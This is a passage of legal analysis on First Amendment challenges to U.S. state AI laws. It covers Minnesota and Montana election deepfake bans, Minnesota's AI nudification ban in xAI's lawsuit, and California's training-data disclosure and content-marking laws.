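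According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the state's ban on election deepfakes first covered the 90 days before an election. Legislators later extended it to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and to the absentee voting period. Offenders face up to 90 days in jail, or five years if there are aggravating circumstances. A state or local candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office.

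This law is better drafted than AB 2839 in one respect, which is that it does not openly favor one viewpoint. A fake intended to "influence the result" can help a candidate as easily as hurt one. But the law allows fakes made with the depicted person's consent, so candidates may publish flattering fakes of themselves while their critics may not publish damaging ones.

Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared Musk's post of the Harris video. Judge Laura Provinzino refused a preliminary injunction in January 2025. She had excluded a declaration by one of the state's experts, the Stanford misinformation researcher Jeff Hancock, because it cited articles that ChatGPT had invented.

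Provinzino held that Kohls lacked standing, meaning he had no injury that would entitle him to sue. The law does not require a disclaimer, but she reasoned that a viewer who reads "parody" will not take the video as real, so a labeled parody is not a deepfake. Franson had standing because she, like Musk, had posted the video without the label.

In California, Mendez had concluded that AB 2839 covered the same video. The statutes differ, but the judges also disagreed about what a label does. On Provinzino's reading, satirists can avoid prosecution with a label in their own words, a much lighter burden than California's screen-filling text. The risk of prosecution then falls on people who share the video after the label has disappeared. The Harris video fooled at least some viewers after it lost its label. Newsom and Senator Amy Klobuchar treated Musk's version as realistic.

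The Eighth Circuit, which hears appeals from Minnesota, upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction to Franson on February 9, 2026, because she had waited 16 months to sue, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*. Franson had voted for the law in 2023, so she could hardly claim that it surprised her. She argued that the court should measure her delay from the 2024 amendments, but these had changed only the dates and penalties, not the basic ban. Her lawyers told the judges that they wanted guidance on the constitutional question. Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" it does not need to give. Franson could still win a permanent injunction later.

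Musk's company X filed its own suit in 2025. Erin Maye Quade, a Minnesota lawmaker who defends the law, called the suit "petty" and "misguided," Fortune reported. In July 2025, Provinzino put X's constitutional claims on hold until the Kohls appeal was over, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). She let the Section 230 claim proceed but rejected it that December because X lacked standing, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

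AB 2655 failed under Section 230 because it imposed duties directly on platforms. Minnesota's law punishes a person who disseminates a deepfake knowing what it is and intending to affect an election, which probably does not cover a platform that merely hosts the video. FindLaw describes X's First Amendment claim as pending but on hold. The appeal it was waiting for has since ended without deciding the First Amendment question.

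### Montana

Montana's 2025 law, SB 25, covers campaign material that uses AI to misrepresent a candidate's position. It applies during the 60 days before voting begins, requires a disclosure with wording set by the state, and carries civil and criminal penalties.

Accountability in State Government, a political committee, mailed voters flyers with altered photographs of state legislators. Some showed candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins to symbolize bills they had supported. Another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills from a gas pump because the candidate had backed a higher gas tax. The committee's lawyers describe the flyers in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). Bartel, a former Republican legislator, is the committee's treasurer.

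Nobody would mistake the gas pump image for a real photograph. The pride flags are a harder case, because a voter could easily believe that a legislator had posed with one. That voter would be misled about what happened, though the picture may still be fair comment on how the legislator voted. A cartoonist could have drawn the same scene without any risk of prosecution.

Three of the candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, who told the committee that he was investigating. The committee sued in May 2026. Gallus then said he would dismiss the complaints, but Judge Susan Watters held that this did not end the dispute. On September 16 she granted a preliminary injunction. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* summarizes her order, in which she found the law content-based and viewpoint-based. Like Mendez, she accepted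 that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections but found that the law was not narrowly tailored to it.

Watters's order protected only the committee and Bartel. She relied on *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not block a policy for people outside the case. The order let the committee run the advertisements it had planned for the fall, as Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*. A rival committee that had not sued was still subject to the law in the same races.

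### False statements about voting

A decision about a different Minnesota statute is the clearest guide to how the state's deepfake law will fare. That statute makes it a crime, within 60 days of an election, to spread information that the speaker knows is materially false, with the intent to keep someone from voting. It expressly covers false claims about who may vote and about the time, place or manner of an election.

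Minnesota lets people with felony convictions vote once they leave prison. The Minnesota Voters Alliance, an election-integrity group, says the state constitution makes them wait until their supervision ends. The group sued because it feared prosecution for saying so, and one county responded with a claim against it. On August 20, 2026, the Eighth Circuit ordered a preliminary injunction for the Alliance. Judge David Stras wrote in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (2026) that the First Amendment protects what the group says, whether or not it is correct.

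The state argued that who may vote is a matter of fact, unlike opinions about who should vote. Stras replied that the lie in *Alvarez*, about having a medal, also concerned a plain fact. He would not treat the statute as a fraud law because it does not require that anyone act on the lie. He also found no historical category of unprotected speech for lies about voting. He therefore turned to strict scrutiny, which in the Eighth Circuit applies to any regulation of false political speech.

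His argument about fraud is open to question because federal mail and wire fraud laws punish a scheme to cheat people even if nobody falls for it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Neder v. United States* (1999). Legislatures can therefore punish some lies before they do damage. But those statutes protect money and property, not votes.

Stras thought the statute restricted both too much speech and too little. Minnesota has contact details for every person under supervision, so it could have told them their rights instead of restricting speech. Meanwhile, the Alliance could still legally advertise that 16-year-olds may vote, which also threatens an honest election. Stras also objected to a provision that let judges forbid speech in advance if there was a "reasonable basis" to expect a violation.

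Provinzino has to follow this decision when she returns to the deepfake law. Like the voting statute, that law punishes a falsehood based on what the speaker knew and intended, without requiring that anyone believed it. *Alvarez* and the Eighth Circuit's decision both depended on whether the harm is of a kind the law has long recognized. Minnesota could argue that a forged recording differs from a false claim because it fabricates evidence. That argument has some force, but it concerns how much harm a deepfake does, not what kind.

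### Whether counter-speech works

Mendez and Stras both preferred counter-speech, or answering false speech with true speech. The idea goes back at least to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1927 that the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence." It rests partly on confidence in listeners and partly on distrust of officials, and these cases support the distrust. Newsom called for a ban after seeing a video that mocked his party's candidate. In Montana, the politicians pictured in the flyers filed the complaints, and a state official investigated their critics during a campaign.

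Confidence in listeners is harder to justify. California's expert told Mendez that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate, and to Grok, X's chatbot, as solutions already working at scale. California had the burden of showing that these alternatives would fail, and Mendez found no substantial evidence that they would, so he did not have to decide which expert was right.

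Research on corrections gives some support to both sides in the litigation. Slaughter and colleagues found in *Community Notes Reduce Engagement with and Diffusion of False Information Online* (2025) that a note cut later reposts of a misleading post by nearly half. It reduced total reposts over the post's life by much less, because much of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

Labels also don't prevent all the harm a deepfake causes. In experiments by the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many who had read a warning and accepted that the video was fake still let the confession influence their judgment of the person. The experiments did not involve an election, and voters may resist more when the target is a politician they already support. *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020)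 found that a political deepfake left British viewers uncertain more often than it deceived them. The uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media, and rebutting a deepfake cannot easily restore trust in other news.

These findings help the states less than they might seem to. If warnings fail to undo a deepfake's influence, the disclaimers that California and Montana require will not undo it either. The evidence against labels is therefore evidence for a ban, which is harder to defend. A legislature that relies on labels has in effect conceded that telling people the truth is enough, and a judge may then ask why the state or the candidate cannot tell them.

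Whether counter-speech works also depends on the medium and how close the election is. The Harris video was on a public platform in July, and national news organizations covered it. Users cannot attach Community Notes to a paper flyer, a phone call or a private message. Candidates for a state legislature may not be able to afford to mail a correction to everyone who received a deceptive flyer. Provinzino's order mentions fake audio, released days before an election in Slovakia, in which a candidate seemed to say that he had rigged the vote. A law would have its best chance of surviving strict scrutiny if it covered only cases like these and the state had evidence that corrections had reached too few people in time. None of the three states wrote such a law.

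### What a narrower law would say

Mendez, Volokh and Hasen all point to lies about voting procedure as the safest target for legislation. Such a statute might forbid giving someone a date, time, place or method of voting that the speaker knows is false, with intent to keep that person from casting a valid vote. It would not mention AI, because a false date does the same harm in a typed text message as in a cloned voice, and a law limited to cloned voices would invite the objection that it left most of the problem alone.

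Minnesota already had a law much like this one, and the state lost in the Eighth Circuit. But that dispute was over voter eligibility, and the state constitution gave the Alliance an arguable case. Nobody can argue in good faith that an election falls on Wednesday when the state has set it for Tuesday. Judge Stras also relied on the state having a list of the people it needed to inform, but the state has no list of voters who received a deceptive text.

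The Supreme Court has suggested that a ban on false voting dates and places is valid. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), an earlier case brought by the same group, it wrote that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about "voting requirements and procedures." Stras read the remark to mean only that a state may do so when its law otherwise satisfies the First Amendment. His complaint about 16-year-olds would also be a difficulty, because a law confined to dates and places omits lies about eligibility, and adding them would raise the Alliance's problem again. The better answer is that a state need not deal with every part of a problem at once, as the Supreme Court held in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015). The ban would probably survive in most courts, though less surely in the Eighth Circuit.

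Such a law would have a better chance in court if only prosecutors could enforce it, and only after the speech had occurred. Requiring proof that a voter relied on the lie would make the offense more like fraud, but the law would then be nearly useless for prevention, since investigators would have to find voters who stayed home because of a particular message. Federal prosecutors have had trouble even when the falsehood was clear. In 2023 a jury convicted Douglass Mackey of conspiring against voters' rights over 2016 posts telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text. An appeals court reversed the conviction in 2025 because the government had not proved that he joined a conspiracy.

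A second statute could forbid using a synthetic voice or likeness to impersonate a real candidate or election official in order to obtain money, personal data or access to a voting system. This would be the easiest to defend, because a fake candidate who collects donations commits ordinary fraud, and laws against impersonating government officials are old. Mendez noted that a privacy group supporting California had compared AB 2839 to such laws but conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly." The second statute would add little to existing fraud law beyond clarity and perhaps a heavier penalty. If a legislature extended it to impersonation meant to win votes, it would no longer be tied to fraud and would face strict scrutiny again.

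Neither statute would cover the Harris video or the Montana flyers, which gave no false voting instructions and took nothing from anyone. They also would not cover the Slovak recording, which may be the most dangerous of the examples. To address recordings like that one, a state could adopt Mendez's suggestion of a claim that only the candidate can bring, with the same proof of actual malice that *Sullivan* requires in a libel suit. The candidate could probably win damages, but an order to take the recording down before the election would be much harder to get. Judges presume that orders forbidding speech in advance are unconstitutional, and a trial on whether the recording was genuine would take longer than the few days left.

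## Minnesota's ban on AI nudification tools

In May 2026 Minnesota enacted H.F. 1606, which makes the owner of an image generator liable when a user turns a photograph of a real person into a realistic nude. Most election deepfake laws instead punish the person who makes or spreads a fake. Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok includes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued just before the Minnesota law took effect. A federal appeals court has since put the law on hold without giving a reason.

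### What the law forbids

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* applies to anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service. They may not let a user "nudify" an image or video with the service, or do it on the user's behalf. The law also bans anyone from advertising a service that does either.

The law defines nudifying as altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable person did not show. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that person. The law uses the state criminal code's definition of intimate parts, which includes the breast, buttocks, groin and inner thigh.

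The ban exempts services that require the user's own "technical skill," such as manual photo-editing software. It covers software that makes the image in response to a typed request.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can also sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The owner is liable even without knowledge, intent or carelessness, and even if the person depicted consented. A company that forbids nudification and blocks nearly every attempt is therefore liable for any attempt that succeeds, on the same terms as a site built for nudification.

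Legislators had heard from three women after a man the women trusted used photographs of them and dozens of others to make sexual images. One of the women did not know where the images were and expected to have to tell future employers about them, according to *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). A ban on sharing such images does little for someone who cannot find out whether anyone has shared them. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, and the House passed it with one vote against.

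### X.AI v. Ellison

xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank denied the emergency order on July 31. The company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill, and Frank (2026) wrote in his *Order* that the delay suggested the harm was not immediate. He cited Judge Provinzino's ruling on Minnesota's election deepfake law, which had also counted delay against the challengers.

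The U.S. Justice Department then filed in support of xAI, Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On September 4 Frank also refused a preliminary injunction. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026), he ruled that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later in the case.

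The Eighth Circuit overrode Frank on October 2 and granted xAI an injunction pending appeal. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* (Carmenaty, 2026). The panel probably saw some merit in xAI's case, but it may only have disagreed with Frank about the delay. In February, the same court had ruled against Mary Franson because she waited 16 months to challenge the election law, while xAI had waited less than three months.

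The scope of the order is also unclear. Ellison is the only defendant, and xAI had asked Frank to stop enforcement only against xAI. People depicted in an image may still be able to sue, and other companies may still face the attorney general. The Eighth Circuit's review was pending on November 4, when Jeff Kosseff wrote about it in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

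### A tool or its pictures

Minnesota first argues that the law does not regulate speech. It says Grok Imagine is a tool, and supplying a tool expresses nothing. In the state's view, users may express themselves with the tool, but xAI cannot assert their rights because the company forbids the images in question and has sued users for making them. The state cites Judge Conway's order in *Garcia* and rulings on software that performs a practical function, including a 2001 decision that upheld an order against a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs.

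The DVD program is a poor comparison. Distributing it was illegal whatever film was on the disc, while Grok Imagine may lawfully add a hat to a senator's picture but may not remove his shirt. xAI's liability to the state therefore depends on what the picture shows, which is the usual mark of a content-based law. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court refused to let Colorado avoid that conclusion by calling talk a treatment. xAI also relies on *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper. The state replies that a newspaper publishes its own speech and xAI does not. That difference is real, but the First Amendment also protects booksellers, who sell books they did not write.

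If the law is content-based, Minnesota has to show that nothing less restrictive would work, except where the images fall in an unprotected category. xAI concedes that the state has a compelling interest in protecting people from these images, so the dispute is over how much else the law covers.

### Overbreadth

xAI's main challenge is to the whole law, like NetChoice's in *Moody*. The overbreadth doctrine lets a company argue that a law restricts too much protected speech even if a narrower law could punish the company itself. It exists because people who fear prosecution tend to keep quiet instead of suing.

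xAI argues that the law covers images with no nudity in them, such as AI pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear, TechSpot reported. It has no exceptions for political, artistic, scientific or medical images, and it bars an adult from using AI to alter a photograph of herself. xAI's examples include images of politicians in a reflecting pool and a boxing ring. According to All Rise News, a legal news site, the American Civil Liberties Union's Minnesota branch and FIRE also had concerns about the law's reach.

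The state answers that most nudified images are nonconsensual and that many, including sexual images of children, have no constitutional protection. It argues that an adult who wants a nude photograph of herself can take one, and that a satirist can draw a shirtless politician or create the image in Photoshop. It also says that the law exempts parody entirely, because nobody mistakes parody for fact.

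The last claim is the weakest. The law's test is whether a viewer would believe that the body part belongs to the person, not whether the viewer would believe that the scene took place. Someone who knows that two senators never boxed each other may still assume that the chests in the picture are theirs. The state also accepts in its brief that the law covers a fully clothed person whom AI depicts in a Speedo. Satirists have long depicted politicians in swimsuits, and the answer that they can use another tool is stronger under intermediate scrutiny than under strict scrutiny.

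Minnesota has a stronger argument about proportion. Under *Moody*, xAI has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones, but it offered examples without numbers. The figures in its complaint support Minnesota. xAI wrote that in 2026 alone it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of child sexual abuse material.

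The precedents on intimate images help the state less than its brief suggests. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), which the state cites for the idea that nonconsensual sexual images are unprotected, the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a ban on distributing real private images because the ban survived strict scrutiny. The court relied partly on the ban's limits, which included a list of exemptions and a requirement that the sender knew or should have known that the person had not consented. H.F. 1606 has neither. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit also applied strict scrutiny and upheld a conviction for distributing a composite image made with a real child's face. Both decisions suggest that a state can ban the worst of these images without a new category of unprotected speech if it drafts the ban carefully.

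### Liability without knowledge

The ban's lack of a state-of-mind requirement may be a bigger problem for Minnesota than its breadth. Kosseff writes that the appeal may settle what state of mind AI companies must have to be liable. The main precedent is Smith v. California, which involved the Los Angeles bookseller Eleazar Smith.

In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court accepted that Los Angeles could ban obscene books. But the city's ordinance did not require proof that the seller knew what was in them, and the Court reasoned that cautious sellers would therefore keep lawful books off their shelves too. The justices contrasted booksellers with grocers, whom a state may hold strictly liable for bad food because nobody has a constitutional interest in the food that a cautious grocer declines to sell.

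Later cases extended the principle. *New York v. Ferber* (1982), which put child pornography outside the First Amendment, still required some element of knowledge before a state could punish anyone for distributing it. Minnesota's law may violate the principle even though it is civil. *Sullivan*, the source of the actual malice rule, cited *Smith* in a civil libel case, and in 1974 the Court held that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault. A penalty of $500,000 is also far larger than most criminal fines.

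Minnesota replies that xAI cannot claim ignorance, because a company that can count its illegal images "knows how to identify" them and has failed to stop them. The parties in *Walters* were divided over the same gap between general and particular knowledge. xAI knows that some users will get past its filters, but it does not know which image will be the next illegal one.

An image generator differs from a bookshop in ways that favor the state. Software can check every picture before the user sees it, whereas Smith could not read every book on his shelves. Grok Imagine also makes the pictures, while Smith only sold what others had written. But a company has to choose how strict to make an automatic check, and the penalty gives it a reason to make the check stricter.

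xAI told the court that under Minnesota's law, a business whose users made 100,000 nudified images could owe $50 billion. That is correct at the maximum rate of $500,000 per image, though a judge could award much less. The state cites an estimate, which All Rise News attributes to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, that Grok made about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in the 11 days after a new editing feature appeared on X. The estimate is not confined to Minnesota, and "sexualized" is a broader term than the law's. But if only one in a thousand of those images counted, the maximum penalty would still be $1.5 billion.

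A better filter would not remove the problem. If users made 3 million attempts and the filter stopped 99.9 percent of them, the remaining 3,000 would again expose the company to $1.5 billion. According to the state's brief, about 65 percent of the images the tool made were sexualized, which implies some 1.6 million others. If a tighter filter wrongly refused just 1 percent of those, it would block 16,000 lawful pictures. Wrongful refusals would only annoy some customers, so the company has a strong incentive to accept them.

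Something like this had begun to happen. xAI told Frank that it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines, and Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that the service had changed in the state before Frank ruled. If the company switched off only the ability to undress people, the law was working as intended. If it also switched off harmless photo editing, Minnesotans lost access to something lawful, as Smith's customers would have.

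### Notice and removal

xAI offers the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 as a less restrictive alternative to Minnesota's ban. The act makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic AI forgery. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publication was meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

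A platform therefore becomes liable only after someone reports a particular image to it, which largely addresses the concern in *Smith*. The act still raises a free speech problem, because a platform facing a 48-hour deadline may remove a lawful picture when it cannot tell whether the complaint is honest. But each removal follows a complaint about one image, while Minnesota's law gives companies a reason to refuse whole classes of requests in advance.

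Removing images after they are reported cannot keep up with the tools that make them, and Minnesota compares it to setting out buckets instead of fixing the leak. At 190 images a minute, a generator would make about 547,000 more in the 48 hours a platform has to remove one. A victim also has to find the image before she can report it, and many never learn who made it.

The state's best authority for regulating the companies that provide the tools is *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), about file-sharing software that people used to copy music and films. The state quotes the Supreme Court's remark that suing the distributor may be the only practical remedy when millions of people misuse a product. But the distributors in *Grokster* were liable because they had promoted their software for illegal copying, and the Court left in place an earlier rule protecting makers of products with substantial lawful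 uses, such as the video recorder. Following *Grokster*, Minnesota could ban services that advertise with slogans like "Undress Any Girl You Want," which the state's own evidence describes. For general image tools, it could require reasonable safeguards and penalize companies that ignore a reported weakness. Such a law would miss some images that H.F. 1606 would catch, but it would base liability on the company's own choices.

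### Images nobody else sees

The federal act punishes publication, whereas H.F. 1606 applies as soon as the tool produces the image. xAI argues that the state has a different interest in images that a user makes and never shares. The closest precedent is *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home.

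In *United States v. Anderegg* (2025), a federal judge in Wisconsin applied *Stanley* to AI-generated images. He dismissed a charge of possessing obscene images of minors because it concerned private possession at home and did not allege that the images showed real children. He let the charges of producing and distributing the images stand. The government appealed the dismissal to the Seventh Circuit.

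*Anderegg* does little to help xAI. Minnesota's law applies only to images of identifiable people, and the state argues that their dignity is injured when the image is created, regardless of who sees it. The Supreme Court has also refused to extend *Stanley* to real child pornography because of the harm to the child. In addition, the *Stanley* right belongs to the person at home. In *United States v. Reidel* (1971), the Court held that a customer's right to possess obscene material does not give anyone a right to supply it, and Minnesota argues that Grok Imagine supplies an image each time it delivers one to the user who requested it.

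## Compelled disclosure in California, from training data to content marks

A state can require the developer of an AI tool to tell the public about it instead of banning it. California has two such laws. AB 2013 requires developers to describe the data used to train their systems, and the AI Transparency Act requires larger developers to mark the images, video and audio that their systems produce. xAI sued Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, over AB 2013 a few days before the law took effect on January 1, 2026. The decision in *X.AI v. Bonta* appears to be the first by a federal court on a state AI transparency law.

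### What developers must publish

AB 2013 covers anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use in California or substantially modifies one, even if the system is free. It reaches back to systems released since 2022. Some security, aviation and military systems are exempt, but small companies are not, as the newsletter Popular AI explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

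Each developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers twelve topics. The developer must disclose where the data came from, including who owned it, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected and first used it. It must also describe what the data contains, such as the number of data points, which it may give as a range, their types, and whether any of the data is personal information or has copyright, trademark or patent protection. Finally, it must explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose, whether and why it cleaned or altered them, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning machine-generated data.

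The law sets no penalty of its own. A legislative analysis expected the state to enforce it through California's general statute against unfair competition.

The training-data summaries posted so far are broad. OpenAI's lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives about 2018 as the start of collection. xAI's uses similarly broad categories. An illustrator cannot tell from xAI's summary whether Grok trained on her drawings, because the law does not require a list of individual works.

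### Judge Bernal's ruling

xAI argued that the law compelled its speech, was too vague to follow and took its trade secrets without compensation. On March 4, 2026, Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, refused a preliminary injunction. He agreed that xAI had standing to sue but found its trade-secret claim too general, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Datasets might be trade secrets in theory, but xAI had not said what made its own special. It had not alleged, for instance, that its methods of cleaning data were distinctive.

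The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Like other laws that compel speech, AB 2013 would face strict scrutiny unless the required words were commercial speech. Commercial speech usually means speech that proposes a transaction, which a web page about datasets does not do. But the Ninth Circuit had also counted required disclosures that inform actual or potential customers about a transaction. Bernal thought AB 2013 fit that description, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*. People choosing among AI models might want to know, for example, whether one had trained on certain medical data.

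xAI countered that the law's real aim was to expose supposedly biased data and so push developers toward different outputs. Bernal found that the language about bias came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and not from the statute or any legislator. Some customers may avoid a model because they think its sources are politically slanted, but he considered that a choice they were entitled to make.

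Bernal then had to choose between the lenient *Zauderer* test for factual, uncontroversial disclosures and the stricter *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech. He was inclined to think AB 2013 met *Zauderer*'s conditions, but the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* except to correct misleading advertising, so he applied *Central Hudson*. The law passed that test for the time being because, he wrote, it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from its datasets.

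He added that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, though not a likelihood. Later evidence might show that high-level summaries do little to help people make important decisions, or that California demanded more than it needed. Consumer curiosity alone is also generally not a strong enough reason for the state to compel speech.

This is difficult for California because the summaries are thin. A doctor who reads that a model was trained on public internet data learns almost nothing about whether the data included recent medical research. The state could help the doctor by requiring more detail, but that would strengthen xAI's claim that it was losing trade secrets.

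Bernal may also have put the burden of proof on the wrong side. The government has to justify its law under *Central Hudson*, and the party that bears the burden at trial normally bears it at the injunction stage too. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court left a federal internet law blocked because the government had not shown that less restrictive measures would be less effective. Bernal treated the lack of evidence as a reason to refuse the injunction, but some of the gaps should probably have counted against California.

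### Facts and opinions

Elon Musk's X had already beaten the state in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The case concerned AB 587, a 2022 law that required large social media companies to send the attorney general regular reports on how they defined and moderated several kinds of content, including hate speech, extremism, misinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. The Ninth Circuit held that X was likely to show that this requirement violated the First Amendment.

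The court reviewing AB 587 reasoned that a company takes a political position when it decides whether rhetoric from campus protests is hate speech or whether posts about election fraud are misinformation. Writing that position into a policy "does not, by itself, convert" it into commercial speech, according to extracts from the opinion published in The Volokh Conspiracy. The reports required by the law therefore faced strict scrutiny, even though it did not tell X to change its rules or publish anything false. The court found that the reports probably failed that test because the law was not narrowly tailored. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce the reporting provisions.

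Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the court suggested a state could still require a company to disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies. X had objected to answering in categories the state had chosen. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because the law required businesses "to opine on" harmful content.

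Most of AB 2013 asks for facts that a developer can look up, such as when it collected a dataset and roughly how large it is. The requirement about data cleaning is harder to defend because the developer must state the purpose of the cleaning. If xAI removed articles it considered politically biased, an honest answer would reveal a judgment much like X's judgments about misinformation. xAI challenged AB 2013 only as applied to itself, so a court could block that requirement for xAI and leave the rest in force.

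### The appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit in May 2026 that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom," according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The outcome depends heavily on a case about drug prices, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), in which a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers explain their pricing. The majority admitted that the usual definition of commercial speech did not suit reports that companies write only because the law requires them. It held that economic information about particular drugs on the market was commercial speech anyway. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part because he thought the requirement to disclose pricing strategy compelled noncommercial speech and failed strict scrutiny.

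A later panel normally has to follow *Stolfi*, so xAI has also asked the Supreme Court to reconsider it, supporting the drug makers' petition in *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). xAI argues that courts give states more room to regulate commercial speech because a business that chooses to advertise can mislead people, but that the state has nothing to correct when a business has said nothing. It also argues that nearly any fact about a company might interest some customer, so under *Stolfi*'s reasoning a state could make Hermès explain how it chooses who may buy a Birkin bag, or make Goldman Sachs publish its junior bankers' hours.

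Judge Danielle Forrest raised a similar concern at the Ninth Circuit hearing on November 18, when she asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. *X Corp.* partly answers her question by barring the state from demanding contested opinions, but it does not limit how many facts a state may demand. That limit would have to come from *Central Hudson*'s requirement of a reasonable fit, a question Bernal postponed.

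California told the court that AB 2013 helps people decide which model to use and that this is "classic commercial speech," according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also argues that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases might come from. This is a sensible reason to want them, but it gives some support to xAI's complaint that the law is partly about bias. Against the trade-secret argument, California says xAI still has not identified a particular secret it would have to publish. xAI answers that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

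Outside groups want the court to go further than Bernal did. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute asks for relaxed review of laws that increase the flow of accurate information about products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, argues that the court should apply *Zauderer* and calls AB 2013 "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label." Food labels are more specific than OpenAI's summary, because they name the main ingredients and the summary names only kinds of sources. But food law lets manufacturers write "natural flavors" to protect a recipe, so a label can be useful without listing everything.

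xAI's brief quotes Brett Kavanaugh, who warned as an appeals judge in 2014 that a bare interest in informing consumers would justify almost any required disclosure. He made the point in a case about country-of-origin labels on meat, and he voted to uphold them, partly because such labels had a long history. Training-data summaries have no history of their own, so California would have to persuade a judge who shares his view that they belong with older product labels.

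The Ninth Circuit had published no decision as of November 28, and AB 2013 remains in force. Bernal has paused the rest of the case. On June 22, the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on the drug makers' petition. The justices make about a dozen such requests a term, according to Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge*. If they take the case and narrow the definition of commercial speech, AB 2013 could lose its main legal support even if California wins in the Ninth Circuit.

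Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a decision for xAI could endanger other laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for instance, require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Publishing a policy a company already follows resembles the disclosures the *X Corp.* court was willing to allow, but publishing an assessment of catastrophic risk is closer to the reports on risks to children, which the court blocked.

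The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in its ruling on California's climate disclosure rules. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the state may require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but for now not other indirect emissions or climate-related financial risk. The permitted requirements mostly cover things a company can measure, while the blocked ones rely much more on estimates and predictions.

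### Marks on images, video and audio

California enacted the AI Transparency Act as SB 942 in 2024 and amended it through AB 853 in 2025. The Act covers companies whose generative AI systems are open to the public in California and have more than a million monthly users, but it does not cover the text those systems generate.

These companies must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems create. As far as feasible, the mark must give the company's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, and it must be extremely difficult to remove. Companies must also let users add a visible label saying that AI generated the content.

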